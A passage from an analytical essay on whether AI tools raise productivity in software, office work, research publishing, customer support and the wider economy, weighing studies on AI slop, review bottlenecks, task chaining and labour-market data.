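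The typical example changed 37 lines, and a maintainer usually closed it within hours. Only 14 per cent of the authors had said from the start that they had used AI. Maintainers' reasons included code that failed to build, fixes for problems that didn't exist, duplicates of other people's work and breaches of the project's rules on AI. In 439 cases they gave no reason, which Raskin and colleagues think may be a sign of fatigue.

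These numbers are small for 10,000 projects. Only 76 had any pull requests marked as slop, and two of those accounted for about two fifths of the total. The true total is certainly higher, because many maintainers close bad submissions without calling them slop. But some of the growth may have come from the word becoming fashionable.

The contributors save most of the effort that a plausible change used to require, and they get a public record of activity that may impress employers. Maintainers lose time even when they refuse a change. One complained that rejecting such pull requests "takes more time than just writing the code". *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) reports that the maintainers of FastAPI, a tool for building web services, call low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". In a denial-of-service attack, attackers send a website so many requests that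 it can't answer real visitors.

Reviewing a beginner's code also used to be a way to teach. Mistakes showed what the beginner had misunderstood, and some beginners later became maintainers. When the mistakes come from a model, this benefit disappears. One mentor felt that mentors were "doing free work for robots to validate their code".

Projects have responded by making it harder to contribute. The terminal program Ghostty requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and understand what they submit, and other projects accept pull requests only by invitation. Outright bans seem to be less common. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI rules in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those 118 projects, 78 per cent allowed AI and 74 per cent required human involvement.

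A project that excludes outsiders loses little code at first. Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that casual contributors made up nearly half of all contributors to popular projects but wrote under 2 per cent of the commits. The problem comes later, when the current maintainers leave and nobody has learned enough to replace them.

Newcomers' share of participation has fallen even in projects that adopted coding agents themselves. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) studied 11,097 projects and found a drop of 3.7 percentage points after adoption, with no clear change in the number of human contributors. Review became 5.3 per cent more intensive on average. This modest increase suggests that the worst accounts come from a minority of projects, probably the popular ones where a contribution looks good on a CV.

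### Workslop: polished documents with little in them

Office workers pass on the same kind of burden in reports, slides and emails. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) use "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task. The sender saves the time it takes to think the matter through, but the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo the work.

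BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025. About 40 per cent said they had received workslop from colleagues in the past month. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that each case took them almost two hours to deal with, and that the researchers estimated the loss at $9 million a year for a firm of 10,000 people.

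Sending such work may also hurt the sender's reputation. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that recipients told researchers they now thought of the colleagues who sent it as "less creative, capable, and reliable". But this only deters people who expect the recipient to notice.

The survey is weak evidence about the size of the problem. Recipients estimated their own lost time and had to guess whether a bad document came from AI. People wrote empty reports before AI existed, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. It also didn't measure how much time senders saved, so it can't show whether companies lost time overall.

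Even if the estimate is right, the loss is fairly small. For 10,000 people, $9 million a year is $900 each, or less than 1 per cent of the cost of an employee on $100,000. Gizmodo reports that the researchers see workslop as a possible reason many companies get no return from AI. By their own estimate, workslop could cancel out a gain of 1 per cent but not one of 10 or 20 per cent.

### A cap on research papers

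arXiv, a website where researchers publish papers without waiting for formal peer review, has a similar problem with its moderators. These volunteers check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards. In September 2024 they had 20,569 submissions to deal with, and two years later they had 40,363, which led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the growth to AI tools that speed up research.

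On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures. Gault (2026) lists several earlier restrictions. Late in 2025, arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to have an established author vouch for them, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

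When authors use AI to turn out papers quickly, they save time but moderators and more careful authors lose it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

The cap resembles Goldratt's advice to slow the other steps to the pace of the bottleneck. It also discourages careless submissions, because rejected papers count towards the limit. But it restricts productive researchers too, since someone with four good papers in a month can submit only two of them. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month, even though AI and laboratory automation can take a researcher from question to result in days.

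Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, but one month is too short to tell. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large groups can avoid the cap by taking turns submitting, because it applies to the person who submits a paper rather than to all its authors. The cap also doesn't limit growth from many people submitting one or two papers each.

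### How everyone can save time while the company loses it

In all these cases, the time one person saves may be more or less than the extra time others spend. Suppose a proposal at the online shop takes five hours to write, and four colleagues each need ten minutes to read it. With AI, the author finishes in two hours, but the proposal is longer and vaguer, so each colleague needs an hour.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
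|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 300 minutes | 120 minutes | −180 minutes |
| Four colleagues together | 40 minutes | 240 minutes | +200 minutes |
| Company | 340 minutes | 360 minutes | +20 minutes |

The author has saved three hours and each colleague has lost 50 minutes, so the company has lost 20 minutes overall, even though the author now writes proposals 2.5 times as fast. If the colleagues are more senior than the author, the company loses more in money terms because their time costs more.

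Individual measures miss this because they credit the proposal to its author and don't link the colleagues' lost time to it. A colleague who finishes less that day will look less productive.

Asking everyone about their savings doesn't help either. Suppose all five people write one such proposal a week and read the other four. Each saves 180 minutes as an author and loses 200 as a reader. All five can truthfully say that AI saves them three hours on a proposal, yet each works 20 minutes longer a week.

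None of them has a reason to stop, because anyone who went back to writing by hand would lose three hours a week and the other four would get the benefit. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. People overuse a shared resource, here their colleagues' attention, because each gets the whole gain and bears only part of the burden. Raskin and colleagues note that other researchers have described AI slop in open-source software as a tragedy of the commons.

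The author could often save colleagues time with little extra work. If the author spent another 30 minutes cutting and clarifying the proposal, and each colleague then needed 30 minutes to read it, the author would still save two and a half hours and the colleagues would lose a total of 80 minutes, so the company would save 70 minutes overall. Osmani similarly recommends that code reviewers refuse to look at a change until its author has explained its purpose and shown that it works.

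But the extra half hour makes the author's own figures worse, so someone else has to insist on it. Colleagues have a reason to do so, but they can also save time by skimming, which passes any mistakes on to operations staff and customers. A manager whose success depends on the number of proposals or merged pull requests has little reason to slow anyone down. Whoever pays for both the author's and the readers' time, such as a department head, has the strongest incentive, provided the department's figures include both. Open-source projects and arXiv have nobody in that position, so the people who handle the extra output can protect themselves only by setting conditions or refusing work.

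## Can companies remove the limit by automating or reorganising the rest of the work?

Companies can raise the limit considerably, but nobody has yet measured a tenfold gain in what a whole company delivers. A company can hand several steps to AI at once, drop approvals, or give a whole product to a few people. In theory, such changes could make people five to eight times as productive on a suitable job. Most figures from practice are estimates or come from companies that sell AI.

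### Bottlenecks move

The best argument for large gains is that people work on whatever is holding them up. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the software developer Armin Ronacher describes this happening in the British textile industry. When weaving became faster, yarn ran short. Faster spinning then required better fibre, and eventually demand for cotton rose so much that people had to mechanise that stage too. Someone applying Amdahl's law to the first fast looms would have correctly estimated the gain from faster weaving alone, but badly underestimated the industry's eventual gains.

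Software could go the same way. If coding takes up 30 per cent of the working time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job is 1.37 times as fast. Suppose specifying, testing and reviewing take up another 50 per cent, and AI then makes them five times as fast. The job now takes 3 + 10 + 20 = 33 per cent of the original time, so it is about three times as fast. The untouched 20 per cent is now the largest part, and the company can work on that next.

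Some evidence suggests that reorganising matters more than the tools alone. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces, but these accounts come from Anthropic's own customers and can't show how large the gains were. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, is a better test. The start-ups in it had the same AI tools and training, and the researchers varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production around AI. The results fit an older finding that information technology pays off mainly when companies change how they work. But start-ups have few habits to change, so large companies may find the same advice harder to follow.

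### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks*, by Mert Demirer (who also worked on the GitHub study), John Horton and three co-authors, explains why reorganising work might raise productivity so much. It treats a job as a series of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. If AI does several consecutive steps, it passes its work from one step to the next, and the person checks only the final result. The paper calls these steps a chain.

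Suppose a job has four steps of one hour each, and a person spends half an hour checking whenever work comes back from AI. The job takes four hours by hand. If AI does the first and third steps, the person spends two hours on the other steps and an hour on two checks, or three hours in all. If AI does the first and second steps, the person checks only once and the job takes two and a half hours. If AI does all four, the person spends only half an hour checking, an eightfold gain.

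AI also makes mistakes. In the model, the person notices any failure at the check and has the AI repeat the whole chain until it succeeds, so

expected human time = time for one check / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the chance that AI gets a step right. If each chance is 90 per cent, AI gets all four steps right 66 per cent of the time. The person needs about one and a half checks on average, or 46 minutes, and the gain falls from eightfold to about fivefold.

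The best arrangement depends on how reliable the AI is:

| Chance that AI gets each step right | Best arrangement | Human hours | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Everything by hand | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | Two chains of two steps | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 80% | One chain of four steps | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% | One chain of four steps | 0.76 | 5.2 |
| 100% | One chain of four steps | 0.5 | 8 |

This company gains nothing from better AI below 50 per cent and should automate the whole job above 71 per cent. Gans and Goldfarb also found that companies may do best to automate several tasks at once, though for a different reason.

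Longer chains help only up to a point, because one failed step spoils the whole chain. If each step is 90 per cent reliable and the check takes half an hour, the gain peaks at about sevenfold, with chains of nine or ten steps. At 95 per cent, it peaks at about fourteenfold, with chains of about twenty steps. A tenfold gain is therefore possible in this model, but only with very reliable AI and long stretches of work that nobody needs to check along the way.

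The gain also depends on the paper's assumption that checking the result of four steps takes no longer than checking the result of one, although the paper notes that each extra step might add some time. If each adds 15 minutes, checking all four takes an hour and a quarter. The gain is then 3.2-fold with perfect AI and about twofold with AI that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. At the online shop, for instance, AI might write the specification, code and tests for the repeat-order button. If it misunderstood the request at the start, the code and tests will agree with each other, and the reviewer will notice the mistake only by going back to what customers asked for.

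Two more assumptions favour AI: that the person catches every failure, and that a repeated attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But an agent that fails because it lacks information will probably fail again.

The order of the steps matters too. In one of the paper's examples, AI is fairly good at two steps out of four and poor at the others. If the good and poor steps alternate, the company does best to use no AI at all. If the two good steps are adjacent, it should chain them, which saves about 13 per cent of the time. An earlier draft, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand AI the research, slides and examples in one block, while a tutor needs the same things in small pieces between a student's questions. A company might therefore gain by reordering its work. The shop could get its lawyers' and designers' decisions before coding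 starts, so the agent doesn't have to stop for them.

It can even make sense to give AI a step that people do better. In another example with three steps, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30 per cent of the time. That step would take a person 6 units of time by hand and almost 12 using AI. But the first step is slow by hand and AI nearly always gets it right, so having AI do all three steps in a row takes 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 if people do the first two.

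The model fits how people use AI so far. In data on which tasks people give to Claude, the steps done by AI are adjacent more often than chance would predict, and people are more likely to give AI a particular kind of step when they also give it the neighbouring steps. A language model guessed the order of tasks for many occupations, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. The data don't measure how much time people save, so the eightfold gain is still only a calculation.

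### Letting AI review the code

Code review is an obvious step to hand to AI next. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82 per cent had used AI for reviewing. AI had made their reviews better, said 78 per cent, while 4 per cent said worse. On speed, 68 per cent said it had made their reviews faster and 11 per cent said slower.

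Yet the developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with incoming pull requests. If anything, they found it slightly harder, probably because people with the most to review are the most likely to try AI. The queue can also grow even when each review takes less time. If AI cuts the time per review by a third but twice as many pull requests arrive, reviewers need 33% more hours.

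Most of these developers use AI as an aid. Among those asked how they use it, 79 per cent have it help them understand a pull request, but only 23 per cent let it post comments automatically. The survey therefore can't show what would happen if AI took over the whole review. It also relies on self-reports, and three of its four authors work at Microsoft, which sells such tools.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test in which the company's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had got past every check in use at the time, so the AI reviewer evidently catches some that human reviewers miss. The test can't show that it could replace them, because it leaves out the bugs that people did catch. Anthropic also gives no figure for false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

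*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that AI-written pull requests at the company that doubled its pull requests took about 22 per cent longer than others from start to finish, even though automated reviewers took over much of the checking.

### Tests instead of reading

A few companies want people to stop reading code. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to Newman and colleagues. Automated tests then have to find the faults that a human reviewer would have found. The existence of this rule does not show how many faults reach customers.

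A computer can run thousands of tests on every change, while a tired reviewer skims the code. But a test finds only the kind of fault that someone thought to test for. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the problem only after merging the fix. In the survey, 40 per cent said they now saw subtly incorrect code more often than before AI, and 26 per cent less often.

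Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, suggests a more gradual route in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026). He thinks reviewers should try to make each kind of comment unnecessary. For example, reviewers used to complain about spacing in code, but programmers wrote a tool that formats all code in the language Go the same way, so nobody has to check for that any more. A company could remove a good deal of review this way, one kind of fault at a time, and would know at each stage what had replaced the reviewer. A test for whether a feature is worth having would be much harder to write.

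Pennarun also warns against adding layers of inspection. If two inspectors each catch 90 per cent of faults, only one fault in a hundred should get through. In practice, the inspectors rely on each other, and the people making the product are less careful because of both. AI reviewers don't become less careful because others are checking too, but if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same faults both times.

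### Fewer approvals

Pennarun's rule of thumb is that every layer of approval makes a process ten times slower. A simple bug fix takes 30 minutes to code and about five hours to get a colleague's approval. The fix takes about a week if the company's architects first have to approve a design, and about 12 weeks if another team has to find time for it. Pennarun says he has never heard a theoretical reason for the rule, and he supports it with experience rather than measurements.

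If he is roughly right, approvals matter far more than coding speed. An agent that codes the fix in 3 minutes rather than 30 saves 27 minutes out of five hours, while removing the review would save about four and a half hours.

However, the rule is about how long each change takes to arrive. Almost all of that time is spent waiting, and developers can do other work meanwhile. If a developer at the online shop finishes one fix a day and each waits a week for approval, the shop still releases one fix a day. Without the approval, it would release fixes at the same rate, but customers would get each one a week sooner and the developer would hear about mistakes while the code was still fresh in mind. Removing a layer of approval raises output only as far as it frees the approvers' time or spares developers the effort of returning to old work.

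Companies also have reasons for requiring approvals. Pennarun writes that as a product gains users, new features eventually add less value on average than their bugs destroy. He therefore thinks companies can drop reviews only if they replace them with something else. His model is Toyota, which eliminated its separate inspection phase and gave every worker a button to stop the production line on finding a defect. American carmakers installed the same buttons, but their workers didn't press them because they were afraid of losing their jobs. Software developers could be similarly reluctant to stop for defects if their company dropped reviews but still judged them by merged pull requests.

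### Small teams that own a whole product

A company can also avoid handovers between specialists by having one person do both tasks. The model in *Chaining Tasks* shows why AI might favour this. Suppose two tasks need different skills of equal value. A generalist with both skills earns twice a specialist's wage, so two specialists are usually cheaper, but they need time to hand over the work. In the model, the generalist becomes cheaper once the handover takes longer than the two tasks together. For example, specialists are cheaper if each task takes two hours and the handover takes one, but the generalist is cheaper if AI cuts each task to 20 minutes and the handover still takes an hour. AI may also make handovers quicker, which would favour specialists, so the paper makes no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader.

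The largest claims for small teams come from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026). *From Horizontal Layering to Vertical Integration* describes two projects in which each engineer handled everything from the screens users see to the database. In the first, four engineers at a traditional software company built a business management system in three months, or 12 person-months of work. The company had estimated 100. In the second, one engineer at an AI start-up built a customer management system in a month and a half, compared with an estimated 50 person-months for a team of six. Relative to the estimates, productivity was about 8 times higher in the first project and 33 times higher in the second.

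In each comparison, only the smaller number was measured. The larger one is an estimate, because nobody built either system the old way, and software estimates can be very inaccurate. If the estimate were twice the true figure, the gain would look twice as large as it was. Six of the seven authors work at an AI company, and they observed the projects from inside. The paper gives no figures for faults, users or maintenance after the systems were finished.

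The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from that of the smaller team. If four generalists without AI would have needed 40 person-months for the first project, reorganising would account for a 2.5-fold gain and AI for a 3.3-fold one. Delivery time fell less than effort did. The first project took three months instead of an estimated six and a half, so the customer got it about twice as fast.

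In these projects, an engineer still had to sign off every line that AI wrote. One engineer said that the day had gone from nine hours of coding and half an hour of planning to mostly design and review. The team no longer had to wait for a separate reviewer, but it also lost a second person's check of the code.

### Who answers for code that nobody has read?

Ronacher worries that someone will still be responsible for software that nobody can understand anymore. More and more people tell him they no longer know what is in their own codebase. He imagines a future in which customers' complaints go straight to agents, which write improvements for other agents to review, and people approve the results in the morning without looking closely. A machine can't take responsibility for a mistake, so the people who approved the code would have to.

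Ronacher sees a parallel in the textile mills, where responsibility for a bad piece of cloth passed from the individual weaver to the factory, which simply replaced the piece. Companies might likewise move responsibility for software upwards, but he doesn't know how. Until they do, he expects people to remain the bottleneck, as they were before AI. The alternative is to slow the machines down. He mentions the project Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust.

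Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from Debian, an open-source operating system, and OWASP, which publishes security guidance, require a person to review every pull request. This keeps someone responsible, but review remains a bottleneck, and an approval means little if the reviewer had no time to understand the change. Pennarun would instead make small teams responsible for the quality of one component each. Each team would agree with the teams that use its component on what good quality means.

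Managers already answer for code they have never read, because they can ask a person who wrote or reviewed it and hold that person to the answer. This practice could be cited against Ronacher, but if agents both write and review the code, managers can ask only the agents. Code authors already seem to understand their own changes less well. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49 per cent of respondents said that authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI, and 26 per cent said less often. Reviewers' understanding may be holding up better, since respondents were about evenly split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase.

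### What Anthropic reports about its own staff

Anthropic has had more opportunity than almost any other company to reorganise around AI, because its staff build the models and can use them before customers do. It also sells the models, so it has an interest in high productivity figures, although it qualifies several of those figures.

Kwa estimated a 2.5-fold rise in research output from the eightfold rise in merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In March 2026, 130 of its research staff estimated how much they produced with the company's best model compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In an earlier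 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a 50 per cent gain. The undated *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports a 67 per cent rise in merged pull requests per engineer.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that employees personally directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It also reports increases in sales closed per salesperson and contracts processed per person. These two measures are closer to delivered output than lines of code are.

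A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025. It says the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters wrote much more code afterwards, and colleagues deleted or reversed AI-written code no more often than code written by people. But the engineers had chosen when to adopt agents, so the keenest or busiest may have adopted them first. The share of juniors among the company's technical staff had also fallen from 21 to 14 per cent, which alone might raise average output, though by far less than fivefold.

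Even here, people are the bottleneck. Agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, and the share of work spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

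The software engineer Lorin Hochstein objects that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business (*Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, 2026). Goldratt's theory supports the objection, because it holds that a step that isn't the bottleneck should be idle much of the time. An idle agent also costs far less than an idle engineer. Keeping agents busy matters less than having people give their attention to the right results.

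Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. It cites Amdahl's law as the reason. It also says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. That would be a tenfold gain for a whole workforce, but none of Anthropic's figures measure such a gain.

### Which steps still resist

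Choosing what to do next is harder to hand over to AI than doing it. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researchers' choice 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. A company that handed over these decisions would avoid some mistakes but lose many good choices, unless it could tell in advance which decisions its researchers would get wrong. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so people still led most of it.

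Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement when it chooses goals, in both engineering and research. Once people have set the goal, agents can do very well. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and those of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

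The final check on work may also be hard to automate. If a model rated its own output above better work by people, it would approve results that a person would have sent back. A software company can reduce that risk by testing much of its output automatically, but someone still has to decide what the software must do to pass.

### Electric motors and office computers

Electricity and computers both took a long time to raise productivity. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often just replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Offices bought computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

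Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. *Chaining Tasks* reproduces it within a single job, where better AI brings small gains until it is reliable enough for the company to rearrange the steps, and large gains after that. A company that gives its developers coding agents but keeps every specification, approval and handover is like a factory that connects a new motor to its old shafts. On this view, the small gains that Chen and Stratton found in companies' output are weak evidence of AI's eventual effect.

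But technologies that never raise productivity also start slowly, and people mostly remember the ones that succeeded, so a slow start isn't evidence that rapid gains will follow.

Unlike the electric power in a factory, an AI agent's output also has to be checked. Its code may be wrong in a new way each time, whereas a motor turns a shaft the same way every time. Companies that reorganise around AI therefore have to find a way to check its output with less work, which electrified factories didn't need.

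In other respects, reorganising is easier for software companies. They can reassign approvals in a week without putting up a new building, so the delay may last years rather than decades. But their tools change every few months, so a company may redesign its work around a weakness that the next model doesn't have.

The precedents don't suggest a gain anywhere near tenfold either. After computers began to raise productivity, American output per hour grew a little over one percentage point a year faster than before for about a decade, which adds up to roughly 15 per cent.

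## Do individual gains add up in other occupations and in the whole economy?

Individual gains add up more easily in some other occupations than in software, but they are usually small. Customer-support agents resolve about 14 per cent more problems an hour with an AI assistant. In Denmark, chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or working hours in the occupations most exposed to them. Even an enormous gain in one occupation raises the productivity of the whole economy only in proportion to that occupation's size. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore assume that AI will take over almost all work, including physical work.

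### Customer support, where beginners gain most

A support agent usually handles a customer's problem alone, so the work doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. If each of 100 agents resolves 14 per cent more problems, the group as a whole also resolves 14 per cent more.

The 14 per cent comes from the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who studied 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The agents gave technical support to businesses, and an AI assistant helped them during conversations. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that their company introduced the assistant in phases, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. Speed improved more clearly than quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved changed little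 on average.

New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best gained little or nothing. This is probably because the assistant passed on the methods of the most capable agents, which beginners would otherwise take months to learn and experts largely know already.

Suppose a beginner resolves two problems an hour and an expert three. If an AI assistant raises the beginner's output by 30 per cent and leaves the expert's unchanged, the expert's lead shrinks from 50 to 15 per cent. Their combined output rises by 12 per cent, from 5 to 5.6 problems an hour.

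A tool that spreads existing methods can't make workers much better than the best among them. In the earlier example based on Jørgensen's data, the best of 100 programmers is about 3.5 times as productive as the median. Even if a tool made all 100 as good as the best, the group would produce only about three times as much. To raise output further, AI would have to use methods that nobody in the group knows.

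AI may even hinder the best workers. *Generative AI in Action* reports signs that AI disrupted the way top performers worked in a customer service experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba.

Faster agents also don't increase the number of customers who need help. If the number of enquiries stays the same, a 14 per cent productivity gain lets the company answer them with about 12 per cent fewer working hours. The company saves money or customers wait less, but the number of problems resolved doesn't rise.

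Gains in trials of other office work are also well below tenfold. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviews studies of writing, accounting, law, translation and other work, in which AI cut the time for a task by 15 to just over 50 per cent. That makes people roughly 1.2 to 2 times as fast on those tasks, without counting the rest of their week's work.

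### Danish pay and working hours

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI and linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported being more productive. Yet neither pay nor hours changed measurably, for individual workers or whole workplaces.

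The study earlier titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out an effect of more than 2 per cent after two years, according to its updated abstract. The result is the same for heavy users, people who reported large gains and workplaces that had invested heavily in AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) previously estimated an average time saving of 3 per cent, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week, and found that little of this reached workers' pay.

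Pay and hours measure productivity only indirectly. If an employee writes twice as many reports in the same hours for the same salary, the workplace records don't change. But if a whole occupation had become several times as productive, employers would probably have wanted far more or far fewer hours from it, and the records show neither. The data end before most workers had access to agents, so they don't capture the effects of newer tools.

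Jobs did change in other ways. Employers gave people new duties, such as overseeing AI or connecting it to other systems, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). Some chatbot users moved to better-paid occupations, though too few to affect average pay.

The best company-level evidence on output still comes from software. The firms Chen and Stratton studied completed at most 12 per cent more work after they adopted agents. Together with the evidence from Danish workplaces, this suggests that moderate gains are possible but a doubling is unlikely.

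### Readers and listeners have limited time

A novelist or musician can make and sell a whole product alone, without a colleague's approval, but the extra output still has to find an audience. Books and music provide a more direct test of whether it does than app stores do, because software can detect which books and tracks AI probably helped to make.

Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles. They found almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but the share of new books containing it passed 60 per cent during 2025. At that share, about 180,000 of the 300,000 monthly releases contained AI text, and the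 number without it was about the same as in late 2022.

Reimers and Waldfogel judged quality mainly by how many ratings a book had received by April 2026. By this measure, the average new book got worse. AI books had fewer and lower ratings than other books. But some of the many additional titles found readers, so the number of moderately successful books rose. The gap between AI books and the rest also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

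The researchers estimated readers' gains as consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. AI books raised it by less than 1 per cent in 2023, over 3 per cent in 2024 and about 7 per cent in 2025. Monthly releases had grown by about 150 per cent, so the percentage gain to readers was about 5 per cent as large as the percentage growth in releases.

A simple version of their model helps to explain why the benefit is so small. Consumer surplus is proportional to

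ln(1 + total appeal of the available books)

where the 1 stands for the option of buying none of them. Suppose the existing books have a total appeal of 1. If publishers release three times as many, all equally good, the total rises to 3 and the surplus only doubles, from ln 2 to ln 4. If each additional book has just a tenth of the usual appeal, the total rises to 1.2 and the surplus by 14 per cent.

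Much of the difference in quality comes from who uses AI. Inexperienced authors and those whose earlier books had few readers were more likely to adopt it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, a little over a third of the gap remained. Authors who were active before AI arrived have published more since 2023, so AI books don't seem to have driven them out.

Music looks like a more extreme case. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that the streaming service received almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44 per cent of all uploads. TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* reports that the share has since passed half. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer classed 85 per cent of those streams as fraudulent in 2025. If that proportion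 still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up less than half a per cent of all streams.

These figures exaggerate listeners' lack of interest. Deezer (2026) leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and its own playlists, so few people come across them by chance. Total streams also include decades of older music, so new tracks of any kind might have a small share. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with other tracks from the same week that Deezer recommends equally often.

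### What one occupation can add to the economy

If 2 per cent of a country's workers, earning average wages, doubled their output and customers bought all of it at the old prices, total output would rise by about 2 per cent. If the same workers became ten times as productive, it would rise by about 18 per cent. But customers are unlikely to want ten times as much of one thing if they have no more of everything else.

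In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. A person or a machine can do each task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. The tasks combine through the same constant-elasticity function that Demirer and colleagues used for software, with the elasticity set at 0.3, which makes the tasks strong complements. If every task but one could be done in unlimited amounts, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

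If machines could suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed, the ceiling that Demirer and colleagues derived for unlimited code would apply to the whole economy. Total output would be multiplied by (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where s is those tasks' current share of the economy and σ is the elasticity.

| What becomes unlimited | Share of the economy | Gain at an elasticity of 0.3 | Gain at 0.5 | Gain at 0.75 |
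|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

By the same formula, at an elasticity of 0.3, total output would rise tenfold only if tasks that make up 99.5 per cent of the economy could be done in unlimited amounts. At an elasticity of 0.5, the required share is 90 per cent, the same as under Amdahl's law.

The 2 per cent share for software is based on the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies. It leaves out much of the work of developers at banks, shops and manufacturers, so the true share may be larger. Even if the share were 5 per cent, unlimited software would add only about 5 per cent to output with an elasticity of 0.5.

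Jones and Tonetti cite computers as evidence that the elasticity is low. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have bought enough of it to raise that share.

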